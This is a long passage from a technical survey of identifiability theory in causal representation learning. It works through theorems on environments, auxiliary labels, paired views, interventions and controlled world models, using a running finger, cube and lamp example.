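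A theorist can shrink the intersection by restricting the mixing functions, the latent distributions, or both. Linear ICA restricts both, allowing only matrices as mixing functions and only independent, non-Gaussian sources. Xi and Bloem-Reddy require only that the mixing function be invertible, but they fix the latent distributions in advance. With enough suitably different environments, every observation then has exactly one latent code. This uniqueness is partly a matter of convention, because the learner chose the latent distributions before looking at the data, so it is not evidence that the coordinates are causes.

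### A worked example with two environments

Let the finger position $z_1$ and the lamp brightness $z_2$ be independent Gaussian variables with mean zero, and let $x=Az$ for an unknown invertible matrix $A$. In the first environment both variables have variance 1, so data from this environment alone can't rule out any rotation of the latent variables. In the second environment the lamp flickers more, so $z_2$ has variance 4, while $z_1$ still has variance 1. The learner is given that the latent variables are independent Gaussians in both environments and that $A$ stays the same, but isn't given the variances.

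Any competing model also has a linear mixing function, so the transition $T$ must be an invertible matrix. That is the mixing test. For the latent test, the competitor's latent variables must be independent in both environments, so both of their covariance matrices must be diagonal:

$$TT^{\top}=\Lambda_1,\qquad TDT^{\top}=\Lambda_2,\qquad D=\mathrm{diag}(1,4).$$

The first equation gives $T^{\top}=T^{-1}\Lambda_1$. Putting this into the second gives

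$$TD=RT,\qquad R=\Lambda_2\Lambda_1^{-1},$$

where $R$ is diagonal too. Entry by entry, with $d_j$ and $r_i$ for the diagonal entries of $D$ and $R$, this reads

$$T_{ij}\,(d_j-r_i)=0.$$

Since $d_1=1$ and $d_2=4$ differ, $r_i$ can equal at most one of them, so row $i$ of $T$ has at most one nonzero entry. Because $T$ is also invertible, it can only reorder and rescale the variables. This rules out the 45-degree rotation, which gives $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. These are independent in the first environment, but in the second their covariance is $(1-4)/2=-1.5$.

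Now suppose both variances are 2 in the second environment. Then $TDT^{\top}=2\,TT^{\top}$, which is diagonal whenever $TT^{\top}$ is. Because both variances changed by the same factor, the second environment rules out none of the rotations that passed in the first.

The failure leads to wrong predictions. Suppose the first latent variable's variance rises to 9 in each model while the second's stays at 1. The true model predicts independent finger and lamp values with variances 9 and 1. The rotated model fits both training environments perfectly, but it predicts that finger and lamp each have variance 5, with a covariance of 4.

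The model class is the same in both versions of the example, but the latent variables can be identified from the data when the variances are (1, 4) and not when they are (2, 2). This is why Squires and Ravikumar include the particular model in their definition. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also give a version of their theorem for several environments, in which only the transitions that pass the latent test in every environment remain. Adding an environment never increases the ambiguity but can leave it unchanged, as the pair (2, 2) shows, so their statement that it shrinks with each added environment is not strictly true.

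Near-ties are a problem in practice. The theorem holds with variances of 2 and 2.02, but the rotated variables then have a correlation of only about −0.005 in the second environment, and roughly 160,000 photographs are needed for that correlation to reach twice its standard error. Reizinger and colleagues make the same point about the rank conditions in many theorems. Two matrices can both have full rank while one is much closer to losing it, and they expect that measuring this closeness could lead to bounds on sample size.

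The result also depends heavily on linear mixing. Suppose the variances go from (1, 1) to (4, 9). With linear mixing, only reordering and rescaling remain possible, because 4 and 9 differ. With an unrestricted smooth mixing function, other transitions are possible too. The ratio of the two environments' densities is constant along certain ellipses in the latent space, and a smooth map can slide points along each ellipse at speeds chosen so that both distributions stay the same. Such a map mixes finger and lamp, and no amount of data from these two environments can rule it out.

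### Noisy sensors and the 2026 theorem

If the mixing is random, two models can fit the same data without any transition between them. Consider a lamp version of a numerical example from Squires and Ravikumar, in which a sensor reports "bright" half the time. The lamp could be on half the time with a perfect sensor, or on three quarters of the time with a sensor that misses it in one case out of three, since $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$. After a "dark" report, the lamp is certainly off under the first model, but under the second it has an even chance of being on, so no relabelling of the lamp's states turns one model into the other.

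Squires and Ravikumar, whose main interest is in extracting concepts from the activations of neural networks, extend the transition argument to noisy mixing under conditions that exclude this case. Their theorem covers a class that combines any latent distribution in $\mathcal L$ with any random mixing rule in a class $\mathcal K$. It makes three assumptions:

- All distributions in $\mathcal L$ give probability zero to the same sets, and their support is the whole latent space.
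- Every mixing rule consists of a continuous one-to-one map followed by a noise process that is the same for the whole class. Different distributions going into the noise process must come out as different distributions.
- The accepted ambiguity $G$ is a group of invertible maps, so it contains the inverse of each of its maps and the composition of any two.

Take a model with latent distribution $p$ and mixing rule $K$. Let $\mathcal T_p(\mathcal L)$ be the set of one-to-one maps that carry $p$ to another distribution in $\mathcal L$, and $\mathcal T_K(\mathcal K)$ the set of those that a different mixing rule in $\mathcal K$ can undo. The theorem is

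$$\mathcal T_p(\mathcal L)\cap\mathcal T_K(\mathcal K)\subseteq G\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{the model is identifiable up to }G.$$

In the proof, two models that give the same data distribution must also have the same distribution just before noise is added, because the noise process never maps different distributions to the same one. This reduces the problem to noiseless mixing, where a transition exists. Since the second model belongs to the class, the transition passes both tests, so by assumption it lies in $G$.

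The shared noise process can be Gaussian with a known covariance. The lamp example violates the assumption of shared noise, because the sensor's error rate differs between its two models. Unlike Xi and Bloem-Reddy, Squires and Ravikumar don't require all mixing functions to produce the same set of observations, so their theorem applies directly to linear ICA with more sensors than sources. They state that if each source has variance 1, the only remaining ambiguity in that case is the order of the sources. Their signs also remain ambiguous, because a source with its sign reversed is still non-Gaussian, independent of the others and of variance 1.

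### The invariance account

Yao and colleagues start from what two datasets have in common. An invariance property, in their terms, is a function that keeps only the aspect of a block of latent variables that is supposed to stay the same. The aspect depends on the kind of data:

| Data | What stays the same for the block | Instance in the table scene |
|---|---|---|
| Paired views | The values themselves | Two photographs of one scene under different lamps share the finger and cube positions |
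| Environments | The distribution | Greasing the table leaves the distribution of finger positions alone |
| Time series | The distribution given the previous moment | The lamp dims by the same rule whether or not the robot acts |
| Several prediction tasks | The latent variables that the tasks use | Two labels both depend on the cube's position |

Besides the invariance itself, the theory requires that the output of a smooth function of the latent variables not be invariant if the function depends on a variable outside the block. The learner must also know which datasets share each invariance and, in general, how many variables each block contains. By the main theorem, an encoder then recovers the block if its output has the invariance and keeps all the information about the block. Variables that belong to no invariant block generally stay unidentified.

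Yao and colleagues first counted 31 earlier identification results as special cases, then lowered the count to 30 in the ICLR 2025 version. The breadth is impressive, but the proof relies mainly on the condition about outside variables. Once that condition holds, the proof is short. The encoder's output is invariant, so it cannot depend on anything outside the block.

That condition can fail even in simple cases. Let finger position and lamp brightness be independent standard normal variables, and let the tilt of the table be independent of both, with a variance that differs between two environments. Rotate the pair (finger, lamp) by an angle equal to the tilt. For any given tilt the rotated pair is still standard normal, so its distribution is the same in both environments, even though its value depends on the tilt. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible map, the data are not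 enough to distinguish this pair from the true one.

The transition argument also casts doubt on one of Yao and colleagues' new results, which states that one soft intervention on each variable identifies every variable up to rescaling, with no restriction on the form of the mechanisms or the mixing function. The ancestor mixture $(z_1,\ z_2+z_1^2)$ passes both tests, because an unrestricted mixing function can absorb it and soft interventions, such as greasing the table, don't distinguish it from the true positions. The mixture also keeps the invariances that the derivation uses, so the condition about outside variables fails. Jin and Syrgkanis likewise found that soft interventions leave some mixing with parents.

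### Why variables need no causal assumptions but the graph does

The invariance theorem does not require the difference between datasets to come from a real intervention. To demonstrate this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain of three variables, like finger → cube → marble, and changed the middle one in an impossible way, which they call a "nintervention". They resampled the cube's position independently of the finger, while the marble still depended on the cube's old position. The joint distribution of finger and marble therefore stayed the same.

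In a small test with a linear Gaussian causal model, a method built for interventional data still recovered the two unchanged variables. The learned block explained about 86% of the variance of the first variable and 87% of the third, but only 6.5% of the second. The test shows that the method can work without a causally meaningful change, though not that it always does.

They also applied the idea to videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affects grooming. They trained a classifier to recognise grooming and penalised differences in its error between videos. In one of two sampling schemes, a well-chosen penalty reduced the bias in the estimated effect from about 100% of the true effect to about 20%, averaged over 20 runs. A much stronger penalty made the results worse. They evaluated the quality of the estimate but did not check whether the classifier had recovered any latent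 variables.

The graph is a different matter. Suppose paired photographs have revealed the finger and cube positions exactly. Their joint distribution still fits an arrow in either direction, and Yao and colleagues describe two ways to break the tie. One is to intervene. The other is to assume a form for the mechanisms, such as

$$z_i=\gamma_i\big(m_i(\mathrm{pa}_i)+u_i\big),$$

with an invertible function $\gamma_i$. This form is convenient because it survives rescaling. If the learner has recovered $h_i(z_i)$ instead of $z_i$, the equation keeps its shape with $h_i\circ\gamma_i$ in place of $\gamma_i$, and methods designed for observed variables can look for the arrows.

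Ng and colleagues recover the full graph even though some variables remain mixed with certain parents, assuming mechanisms with additive noise and environments that differ enough. Recovering each variable separately is therefore not always necessary for recovering the graph, although Yao and colleagues treat it as a precondition. When a learner can recover only blocks of variables, Yao and colleagues suggest studying causal links between whole blocks, which they leave for future work.

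### The exchangeable-mechanisms account

Unlike Yao and colleagues, who start from what stays the same, Reizinger and colleagues start from what varies. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if shuffling it doesn't change its joint distribution. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence has the same distribution as one generated by drawing a parameter at random and then drawing every observation independently, given that parameter. Reizinger and colleagues treat each environment as one such sequence with its own parameter. If the parameter never varies, all environments have the same distribution, and the learner in effect has only one dataset.

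A cause and its effect are described by two parameters, $\theta$ for the distribution of the cause and $\psi$ for the mechanism that produces the effect. Guo and colleagues showed that independent mechanisms correspond to independent $\theta$ and $\psi$, and that the causal direction can be identified from the data when both parameters vary. Reizinger and colleagues later proved that it can be identified even if only one of them varies.

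In the weather station example, only $\theta$, the distribution of altitudes, varies between Austria and Switzerland. If we instead factorize the joint distribution from temperature to altitude, both factors change because $\theta$ does, so their parameters are not independent.

Reizinger and colleagues call variation in the cause or the mechanism both necessary and sufficient for identifying the causal direction. It is necessary only if one assumes nothing about the form of the mechanisms. LiNGAM, which assumes linear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise, identifies the direction from a single distribution.

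The same framework covers latent variables, with these as the cause and the observations as the effect. It reveals an ambiguity in the worked example above. In the second environment, the lamp's variance may have risen from 1 to 4, or it may have stayed at 1 while the camera became twice as sensitive to the lamp, and the data would be the same either way. Reizinger and colleagues use this equivalence to turn a theorem about changing latent variables and a fixed sensor into one about fixed latent variables and a sensor that changes in a matching way. Their medical example contrasts patients who have different conditions with a single patient examined by several methods.

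The equivalence also means that a learner can't conclude from the data alone that the world changed and the camera didn't. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) concludes more generally that changes across environments help only if the model restricts which parts of the mechanisms and the measurement may change.

One could recover the noise terms, the $n$ causal variables and their graph by using $n+1$ environments for the noise and another $n$ for the rest. Reizinger and colleagues argue that, under extra conditions on the noise and the mechanisms, $n+1$ suitable interventions can serve both purposes. For finger, cube and lamp, that means four environments instead of seven. Their argument builds on the theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis, so the causal variables are identified only up to the ambiguity that theorem allows.

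### What each framework leaves to separate proofs

The transition argument reduces identification to finding the intersection of two sets, but the intersection still has to be computed. That took a few lines of matrix algebra in the Gaussian example. For nonlinear mixing it is usually the hard part, and every model class needs its own proof. Yi and colleagues, who extend the argument to environments and to predictions for unseen ones, also separate the general step from these model-specific proofs. The two tests compare latent distributions, not graphs, so if two graphs fit the same latent distribution in every environment, choosing between them requires a separate argument.

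The invariance account requires checking, for each setting, that outside variables break the invariance. Yao and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't directly include proofs from nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables, such as labels or time segments. Reizinger and colleagues prove their theorem on the direction of the causal arrow only for two observed variables, though they expect it to extend to more. For latent variables, they show that several existing theorems depend on varying parameters, but the other assumptions of those theorems must still hold.

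Discrete data mostly fall outside the general frameworks, although Squires and Ravikumar cover some mixture models. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove their results for binary latent variables separately. They give one theorem that holds for almost all parameter values and a strict one that holds without exception. The strict theorem requires, among other things, that each latent variable have at least two measurements that respond to it alone.

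## Identification from labels, time and paired observations

A label on each photograph, a second photograph of the same scene, and the order of frames in a video each add a condition that the transition between two models must satisfy. How much ambiguity remains depends on what changes and on what the learner knows about the change.

### Labels and other auxiliary variables

Suppose every photograph comes with an extra observation $u$, such as the hour of the day or the name of the person operating the robot. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, study the model

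$$x=g(z)+\varepsilon,\qquad p(z\mid u)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big).$$

Given $u$, the latent variables are independent, and each follows an exponential family distribution. Its $k$ sufficient statistics $T_{ij}$ are fixed functions, and their weights $\lambda_{ij}$ depend on $u$. The factor $Q_i$ doesn't depend on $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to one. For a Gaussian variable whose mean and variance both change with $u$, the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$, so $k=2$. If the mean is always zero, $z^2$ is enough and $k=1$. The mixing function can be any one-to-one function that is the same for every $u$.

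The theorem requires $nk+1$ values $u_0,\dots,u_{nk}$ for which the $nk$ differences $\lambda(u_l)-\lambda(u_0)$ are linearly independent. For three Gaussian variables with changing means and variances, that takes seven labels. A dataset with ten class labels can meet the condition for at most four such variables.

To prove the theorem, Khemakhem and colleagues first remove the noise, which has the same distribution in both models. The log density of a photograph is then

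$$\log p(x\mid u)=\log\operatorname{vol}J_{g^{-1}}(x)+\sum_i\log Q_i(z_i)+\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}(u)\,T_{ij}(z_i)-\sum_i\log Z_i(u),$$

where $z=g^{-1}(x)$ and the first term measures how much $g^{-1}$ stretches or shrinks space around $x$. That term is awkward because $g$ is unknown, but it is the same for every $u$. Subtracting the log density at $u_0$ removes it, along with the $Q_i$. What remains, for each of the other $nk$ labels, is an equation that is linear in the statistics. Two models that fit the same data must agree on all $nk$ equations, and linear independence makes it possible to solve them:

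$$T(z)=A\,\hat T(\hat z)+c,$$

with an invertible matrix $A$ and a constant vector $c$.

Take the finger and lamp again, as independent Gaussians with mean zero. With an unrestricted smooth mixing function, two environments could not separate them. Three can, for example with variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Subtracting the first log density from the second leaves $\tfrac38z_1^2$ plus a constant, so any competing model of the same form must satisfy

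$$z_1^2=a\,\hat z_1^2+b\,\hat z_2^2+c.$$

The left side is never negative, and it is zero along a whole line of latent settings, wherever the finger is at the origin. If $a$ and $b$ were both positive, the right side would reach its minimum at a single point, and if either were negative, it would take negative values. So one of them is zero, and $z_1$ is a rescaled copy of a single variable in the competing model.

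When the means change too, both $z_1$ and $z_1^2$ must be sums of functions that each depend on one competing variable. But if $z_1=p(\hat z_1)+q(\hat z_2)$, its square contains the product $2pq$, which is not such a sum unless $p$ or $q$ is constant. Khemakhem and colleagues prove, assuming some smoothness, that if $k\ge2$, or if $k=1$ and the statistics are not monotonic, then $A$ only reorders the variables and acts on each one's statistics separately.

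The exception is important in practice. If the variables are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and only their means change with $u$, rotating them gives variables that are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, so more labels cannot distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones. A corrigendum withdraws the original paper's claim that the theorem also covers discrete observations, because the proof contained an error.

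### Labels when the latent variables cause one another

The assumption that the hidden variables are independent given the label fails when a finger pushes a cube, because the cube's position still depends on the finger's even when we know who operates the robot. If the push is the same under every label, the theorem can still identify independent variables behind the photographs, but they are the noise terms $N_1$ and $N_2$, and the effect of the push becomes part of the mixing function. This model and the one in which the finger pushes the cube are the pair from earlier, which fit all the data equally well but give different predictions for what happens when someone holds the cube still.

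A push that varies with $u$ is harder to absorb, because the mixing function has to stay the same. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, which appeared in its journal version in 2026, use this to allow any acyclic graph. Their mechanisms are linear,

$$z_i=\sum_j\lambda_{ji}(u)\,z_j+n_i,$$

with Gaussian noise whose mean and variance also depend on $u$. For finger and cube, the log density now contains the product $z_1z_2$ as well as $z_1$, $z_2$ and their squares. That makes five statistics, so the theorem needs six sufficiently different values of $u$.

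Variation in the causal influences is not enough to identify the variables. If $z_2=\lambda(u)z_1+n_2$, then for any constant $b$, $z_2-bz_1$ obeys an equation of the same form with $\lambda(u)-b$ in place of $\lambda(u)$. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a reference condition, $u=0$, in which every causal influence vanishes. Then $b$ must be zero, and the data determine each variable up to order, linear rescaling and a shift. They suggest applying this to cell imaging, where some compounds block the interaction between two groups of proteins. On the table, the reference condition could be a finger held in the air, which comes close to a hard intervention.

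They add that the data needn't include the reference condition, because the assumption only restricts which functions $\lambda$ can be. That works if $u$ varies continuously and $\lambda$ equals its Taylor series, so that its values on an interval fix its value at 0, but not for a finite set of labels, because a flexible function can be zero at an unobserved label and take any values at the observed ones. Liu and colleagues used a finite set of labels in their simulations. They drew the causal weights between 0.1 and 2, so none was ever zero, and switched off the penalty that enforces the reference condition after finding that it made little difference. With two variables, the recovered ones had a correlation of about 0.96 with the true ones, but this is no evidence for the assumption, because $z_2-bz_1$ would have fitted those data equally well. Replacing the Gaussian noise with uniform,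 Laplace or gamma noise lowered the correlation from 0.95 to about 0.83.

A weaker theorem shows that when only some influences vanish at the reference condition, a variable is still identifiable if all the influences on it vanish, even if its parents are not identifiable. In the chain finger → cube → marble, suppose the finger's push on the cube never changes but the cube's effect on the marble does. The marble's position is then identifiable, but the cube's remains mixed with the finger's. The graph may not be identifiable either, because subtracting the fixed push from the cube's position gives an equivalent model with an extra arrow from the finger to the marble. If every variable is identifiable, the graph is too, provided the latent variables have no accidental independences and the parameters of different mechanisms vary independently with $u$.

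### Two views of the same scene

Suppose the camera photographs a scene twice, and someone turns the lamp up or down in between. The finger and cube positions are the same in both pictures. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* proves that such pairs identify the block of unchanged variables, called the content, even if these variables cause one another or affect the variables that change, called the style. The style must not affect the content, because the content would then change too.

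The learner has to know how many content variables there are. The mixing function must be smooth and invertible, practically every combination of latent values must be possible, and every style variable must sometimes change, including by small amounts. The learner then trains an encoder $h$, with one output between 0 and 1 per content variable, to minimise

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert h(x)-h(\tilde x)\rVert^2-H(h(x)),$$

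where $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the two views and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the outputs are spread.

The first term is zero only if both views get the same code. If the code depended on the lamp anywhere, there would be a region of latent space where a small change in brightness changed the code. Pairs from that region have positive probability, so the first term would be positive. A constant code would also make the first term zero, but the entropy term prevents this. Entropy is highest when the outputs are uniform, and the proof shows that a smooth function of content alone with uniform outputs must be invertible. The distribution-function construction that produced false sources earlier shows that such a code exists. Contrastive learning, which pulls the codes of paired images together and pushes those of other images apart, approximates this objective when the number of images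 is large.

Pairs of photographs are more informative than two separate piles. Comparing two piles did not reveal the earlier rotation of finger and lamp by the table's tilt, but comparing two views of one scene does, because the rotated values change when the tilt changes.

Engineers usually make the second view by editing the first. In the 2021 experiments on rendered objects, a classifier that used the learned code scored 0.14 on object class when the edit was a small crop, 0.42 when it was a colour distortion and 1.00 when it was both. None of these edits changes the object's class. When the experimenters instead changed the position, rotation or colour variables and rendered the scene again, the score was 1.00 every time. The theorem covers changes to latent variables, which a crop only roughly imitates.

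Two views never separate the variables inside the shared block, but further views can if they overlap differently. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets each view depend on only some latent variables and proves that the block shared by any group of views is identifiable. If one sensor responds to finger and cube, another to cube and lamp, and a third to finger and lamp, each pair of sensors shares exactly one variable, so all three variables are separately identifiable. *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) proves a similar result for different types of data, such as images and text. It allows arrows from shared variables to those specific to one type, but not the reverse.

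### Pairs from before and after an intervention

Shared views identify blocks of variables but not the causal graph. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) recovers both the variables and the graph from pairs of observations taken before and after an intervention, without knowing which variable the intervention changed. In each pair, at most one variable undergoes a hard intervention, which gives it a new random value. Every variable must be the target in some pairs. All the other noise terms keep their values, so if someone moves the finger, the cube responds as it would have in that same scene. Each latent variable must be a single real number and, once its parents are fixed, an invertible function of its own noise.

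Two models then give the same distribution of pairs if and only if one can be turned into the other by reordering the variables, rescaling each one and relabelling the graph to match.

1. With $n$ latent variables, a pair is a point in a space of $2n$ dimensions. Pairs with a given target fill a surface of only $n+1$ dimensions, $n$ for the starting state and one for the new value. Different targets give different surfaces, so the transition must carry each surface of one model onto a surface of the other. This matches up the targets.
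2. After an intervention on variable $i$, its new value is independent of the starting state in both models. The transition therefore turns one random number into another in a way that leaves no trace of the other variables. For single real numbers, this is possible only if the transition for that variable ignores the others. Pairs of numbers would leave room for rotations.
3. Since the transition now acts on each variable separately, it also has to match the mechanisms and the arrows.

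These pairs distinguish the two models that fit all the earlier data equally well, because dropping the cube at a random spot is a hard intervention on its position $Z_2$ but not on the alternative variable $W_2=Z_2-Z_1$.

Such pairs are hard to get. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a video of someone interacting with a system may approximate them. But if the lamp flickers while a hand moves the cube, two things have changed, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also excludes soft interventions. Separate sets of photographs from before and after an intervention are much easier to collect, but they don't show how any one scene would have changed.

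### Sparse dependence and known targets over time

In a video, the previous state can serve as the auxiliary variable. The finger and the cube can then affect each other, as long as every effect takes at least one frame, because their current positions can still be independent given the past.

*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) adds the assumption that each latent variable depends on only a few past variables or actions. The learner fits the video while using as few arrows as possible. To see why this can separate variables, let $a$ be an action and differentiate the log density of the next state with respect to $a$ and to a variable $\hat z_j$ of a competing model. As with subtraction, the stretching term drops out, leaving

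$$\frac{\partial^2\log\hat p}{\partial a\,\partial\hat z_j}=\sum_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial\hat z_j}\,\frac{\partial^2\log p}{\partial a\,\partial z_i}.$$

If the action moves only the finger, the sum has one term, which is nonzero for every $\hat z_j$ that helps determine $z_1$. A model with the variables $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ therefore needs two arrows from this action, while the true model needs one.

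This fails when actions don't single out variables. Suppose one button moves the finger and brightens the lamp by equal amounts, with independent Gaussian noise of equal variance. Then $z_1-z_2$ doesn't respond to the button, so a model that uses it as a variable is sparser than the true model. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) shows which variables remain mixed when the graph isn't sparse enough to separate them all.

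*CITRIS* (2022), a method for videos with interventions, instead assumes that the learner knows the targets. Each frame comes with a list of zeros and ones that marks which variables someone has just intervened on. The interventions can be soft, and a causal variable can have several dimensions, such as a position in space. But if two variables are always targeted together, the learner cannot use the list to tell them apart. The method also assumes that every effect takes at least one frame. This fails if the camera is so slow that the cube moves within the same frame as the finger. A later version, iCITRIS, allows such instantaneous effects but requires hard interventions, according to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022). *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on a physical device with known factors, and CITRIS failed to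 recover them.

Sometimes nobody records when the mechanisms change. Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems*, study systems that switch between a few regimes, such as a ball that changes direction when it hits a wall. The regimes must tend to persist and differ enough that a stretch of video is enough to tell which one is active. Within a regime, the past shifts only the mean of the next state, so this alone identifies the latent variables only up to an affine map, as in the exception to the label theorem. If the noise variances also differ suitably between regimes, only the order and scale of the variables remain undetermined, as in the linear example with two environments.

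*TRACE* covers mechanisms that change gradually, as when a greased table slowly dries. Training uses labelled videos of each pure condition, and every intermediate mechanism must be a weighted average of the pure ones. The weights are then identifiable along with the latent variables. The theorem allows at most one more pure mechanism than there are latent variables, though the method sometimes worked with more.

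### Actions and world models

A controlled world model predicts how the state of the world will respond to an action. Some recent ones never predict pixels. They encode each image as a short vector and predict the vector for the next image. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when this recovers both the state and the effect of actions. In their setting, an invertible camera function produces the images, and the state follows

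$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t+\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is independent Gaussian noise. States and actions are jointly Gaussian, and the state has a standard normal distribution at every step. The learner minimises the squared prediction error over encoders whose output is also standard normal.

Two margins must be positive. The representation margin is

$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(R)-\lambda_{\max}(R)^2,\qquad R=\mathrm{Cov}(Az_t+Ba_t),$$

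where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of $R$ are the shares of variance that one can predict in different directions of the state. If the most predictable direction has a share of 0.6, any purely nonlinear feature of the state has a share of at most $0.6^2=0.36$. A positive margin means that even the least predictable direction beats this, so the best encoder uses no nonlinear features. If the world has no noise, then $R$ is the identity matrix and the margin is zero, because every function of a perfectly predictable state is perfectly predictable too.

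The transition margin $\rho$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of actions given the state. It measures how much the robot varies its actions in the same state. Suppose the state is a single number and the robot always chooses $a_t=z_t$. A world with $A=0.5$ and $B=0.3$ then produces the same data as one with $A=0.8$ and $B=0$, in which actions have no effect.

When both margins are positive, every optimal model recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection, and its predictor gives the correct average next state for every action, including actions the robot rarely took. The rotation can leave finger and lamp mixed, so this result is weaker than identifying separate causal variables. It is enough for a planner that looks for actions leading close to a goal, because rotations and reflections preserve distances.

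Even a positive margin causes problems if it is small. The proved bound on the error in the recovered state grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$. For actions, Zhang and colleagues construct a predictor whose extra error is $\delta$ on the robot's usual actions but $\delta/\rho$ on actions that vary equally in all directions. If the robot adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its usual choice, $\rho$ is 0.01, and the extra error is a hundred times larger on the equally varied actions. The construction shows that a model can fit well and still have errors this large, but it doesn't show that training will find such a model.

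Simulations with two latent variables and four nonlinear camera functions showed the same pattern. Without random variation in the actions, the models predicted the results of usual actions well but those of other actions badly, and planners that relied on them missed their goals. With enough variation, the planning error almost disappeared. The representation margin was less decisive. A positive margin is sufficient for recovery, but errors changed smoothly as the margin passed through zero, with no sign of a sharp threshold.

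## Identification from interventions and changing environments

Measuring gene activity in a single cell usually destroys it, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after a treatment. They can only compare a batch of untreated cells with a batch of treated ones. A change to a single mechanism still causes a detectable difference between these unpaired batches.

Suppose environment 1 differs from a baseline, environment 0, only in the mechanism of $z_i$. Dividing one latent density by the other cancels all the other factors. The mixing function is the same in both environments, so its stretching term cancels too:

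$$\frac{p^1(x)}{p^0(x)}=\frac{p^1_i(z_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)}{p^0_i(z_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)},\qquad z=g^{-1}(x).$$

The learner can estimate the left side from photographs alone, and the right side depends only on the changed variable and its parents. Extracting $z_i$ from this ratio requires further assumptions, which differ between theorems.

### The linear case

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, study linear mechanisms with linear mixing, where the trace shows up in the covariances. Take the finger and the cube with $Z_1=N_1$ and $Z_2=Z_1+N_2$, where both noises have variance 1. The inverse of their covariance matrix is

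$$\Theta_0=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the finger starts to move more widely, so that $Z_1$ has variance 4, the inverse covariance changes by

$$\Theta_{\text{finger}}-\Theta_0=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac34&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1. If someone instead drops the cube at random spots with variance 1, the arrow into the cube disappears and the inverse covariance becomes the identity matrix. The change is then

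$$\Theta_{\text{cube}}-\Theta_0=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2.

These ranks follow a general rule. The inverse covariance is a sum with one term per mechanism,

$$\Theta=\sum_i b_i b_i^{\top},$$

where $b_i^{\top}z$ is the noise of $z_i$ divided by its standard deviation. In the baseline, $b_1=(1,0)$ and $b_2=(-1,1)$. An intervention on one variable replaces one $b_i$, so the inverse covariance changes by the difference between two such terms, which has rank at most 2. If the variable has no parents, $b_i$ has a single nonzero entry both before and after, so the two terms are proportional and the rank is 1.

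The learner doesn't see $Z$, only sensor readings $X=GZ$. Let $H$ be the matrix that undoes the mixing, so that $Z=HX$. The inverse covariance of the readings is $H^{\top}\Theta H$, and the change between environments is $H^{\top}(\Theta_k-\Theta_0)H$. Since the rows of $H$ are linearly independent, this has the same rank as the change in the latent variables. (With more sensors than latent variables, the pseudoinverse takes the place of the ordinary inverse.)

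Suppose the sensors record $X_1=Z_1+Z_2$ and $X_2=Z_1-Z_2$. The learner then finds the two changes

$$-\frac{3}{16}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&-3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row of the rank-1 matrix is a multiple of $(1,1)$. Taking the inner product of $X$ with $(1,1)$ gives $X_1+X_2=2Z_1$, the finger position up to scale. This works because the change is $-\tfrac34 h_1h_1^{\top}$, where $h_1$ is the row of $H$ that extracts $Z_1$.

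To find the cube, the learner looks for a combination of readings that is uncorrelated with the finger in the photographs where someone dropped the cube at random. The only such combinations are multiples of $X_1-X_2=2Z_2$. The ranks also give the direction of the arrow, because a change of rank 2 means that the variable intervened on has a parent.

In a larger graph, the learner starts with the rank-1 changes and removes the directions it finds. An intervention on a variable whose parents have all been found then also produces a rank-1 change, so the learner can repeat this step until it has found every variable. Squires and colleagues prove that a baseline and one hard intervention on each latent variable determine the whole graph, and the variables up to order and scale. The result does not require knowing in advance how many latent variables there are, which dataset is the baseline, or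 which variable each intervention changed.

Data can contradict the single-mechanism assumption. If the change in the inverse covariance has rank 3 or more, more than one mechanism has changed, and Squires and colleagues give a statistical test based on their rank condition. For cells exposed to drugs, the assumption means that each drug disturbs a single process. Squires and colleagues don't expect this of every drug and suggest keeping only the selective ones.

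### When an intervention is missing or too weak

If nobody intervenes on the cube, the model with independent latent variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2-Z_1$ fits both remaining datasets, because making the finger move more widely doesn't affect $N_2=Z_2-Z_1$. So in the worst case, the learner needs an intervention on every latent variable. When the causal variables are observed, one fewer intervention is enough.

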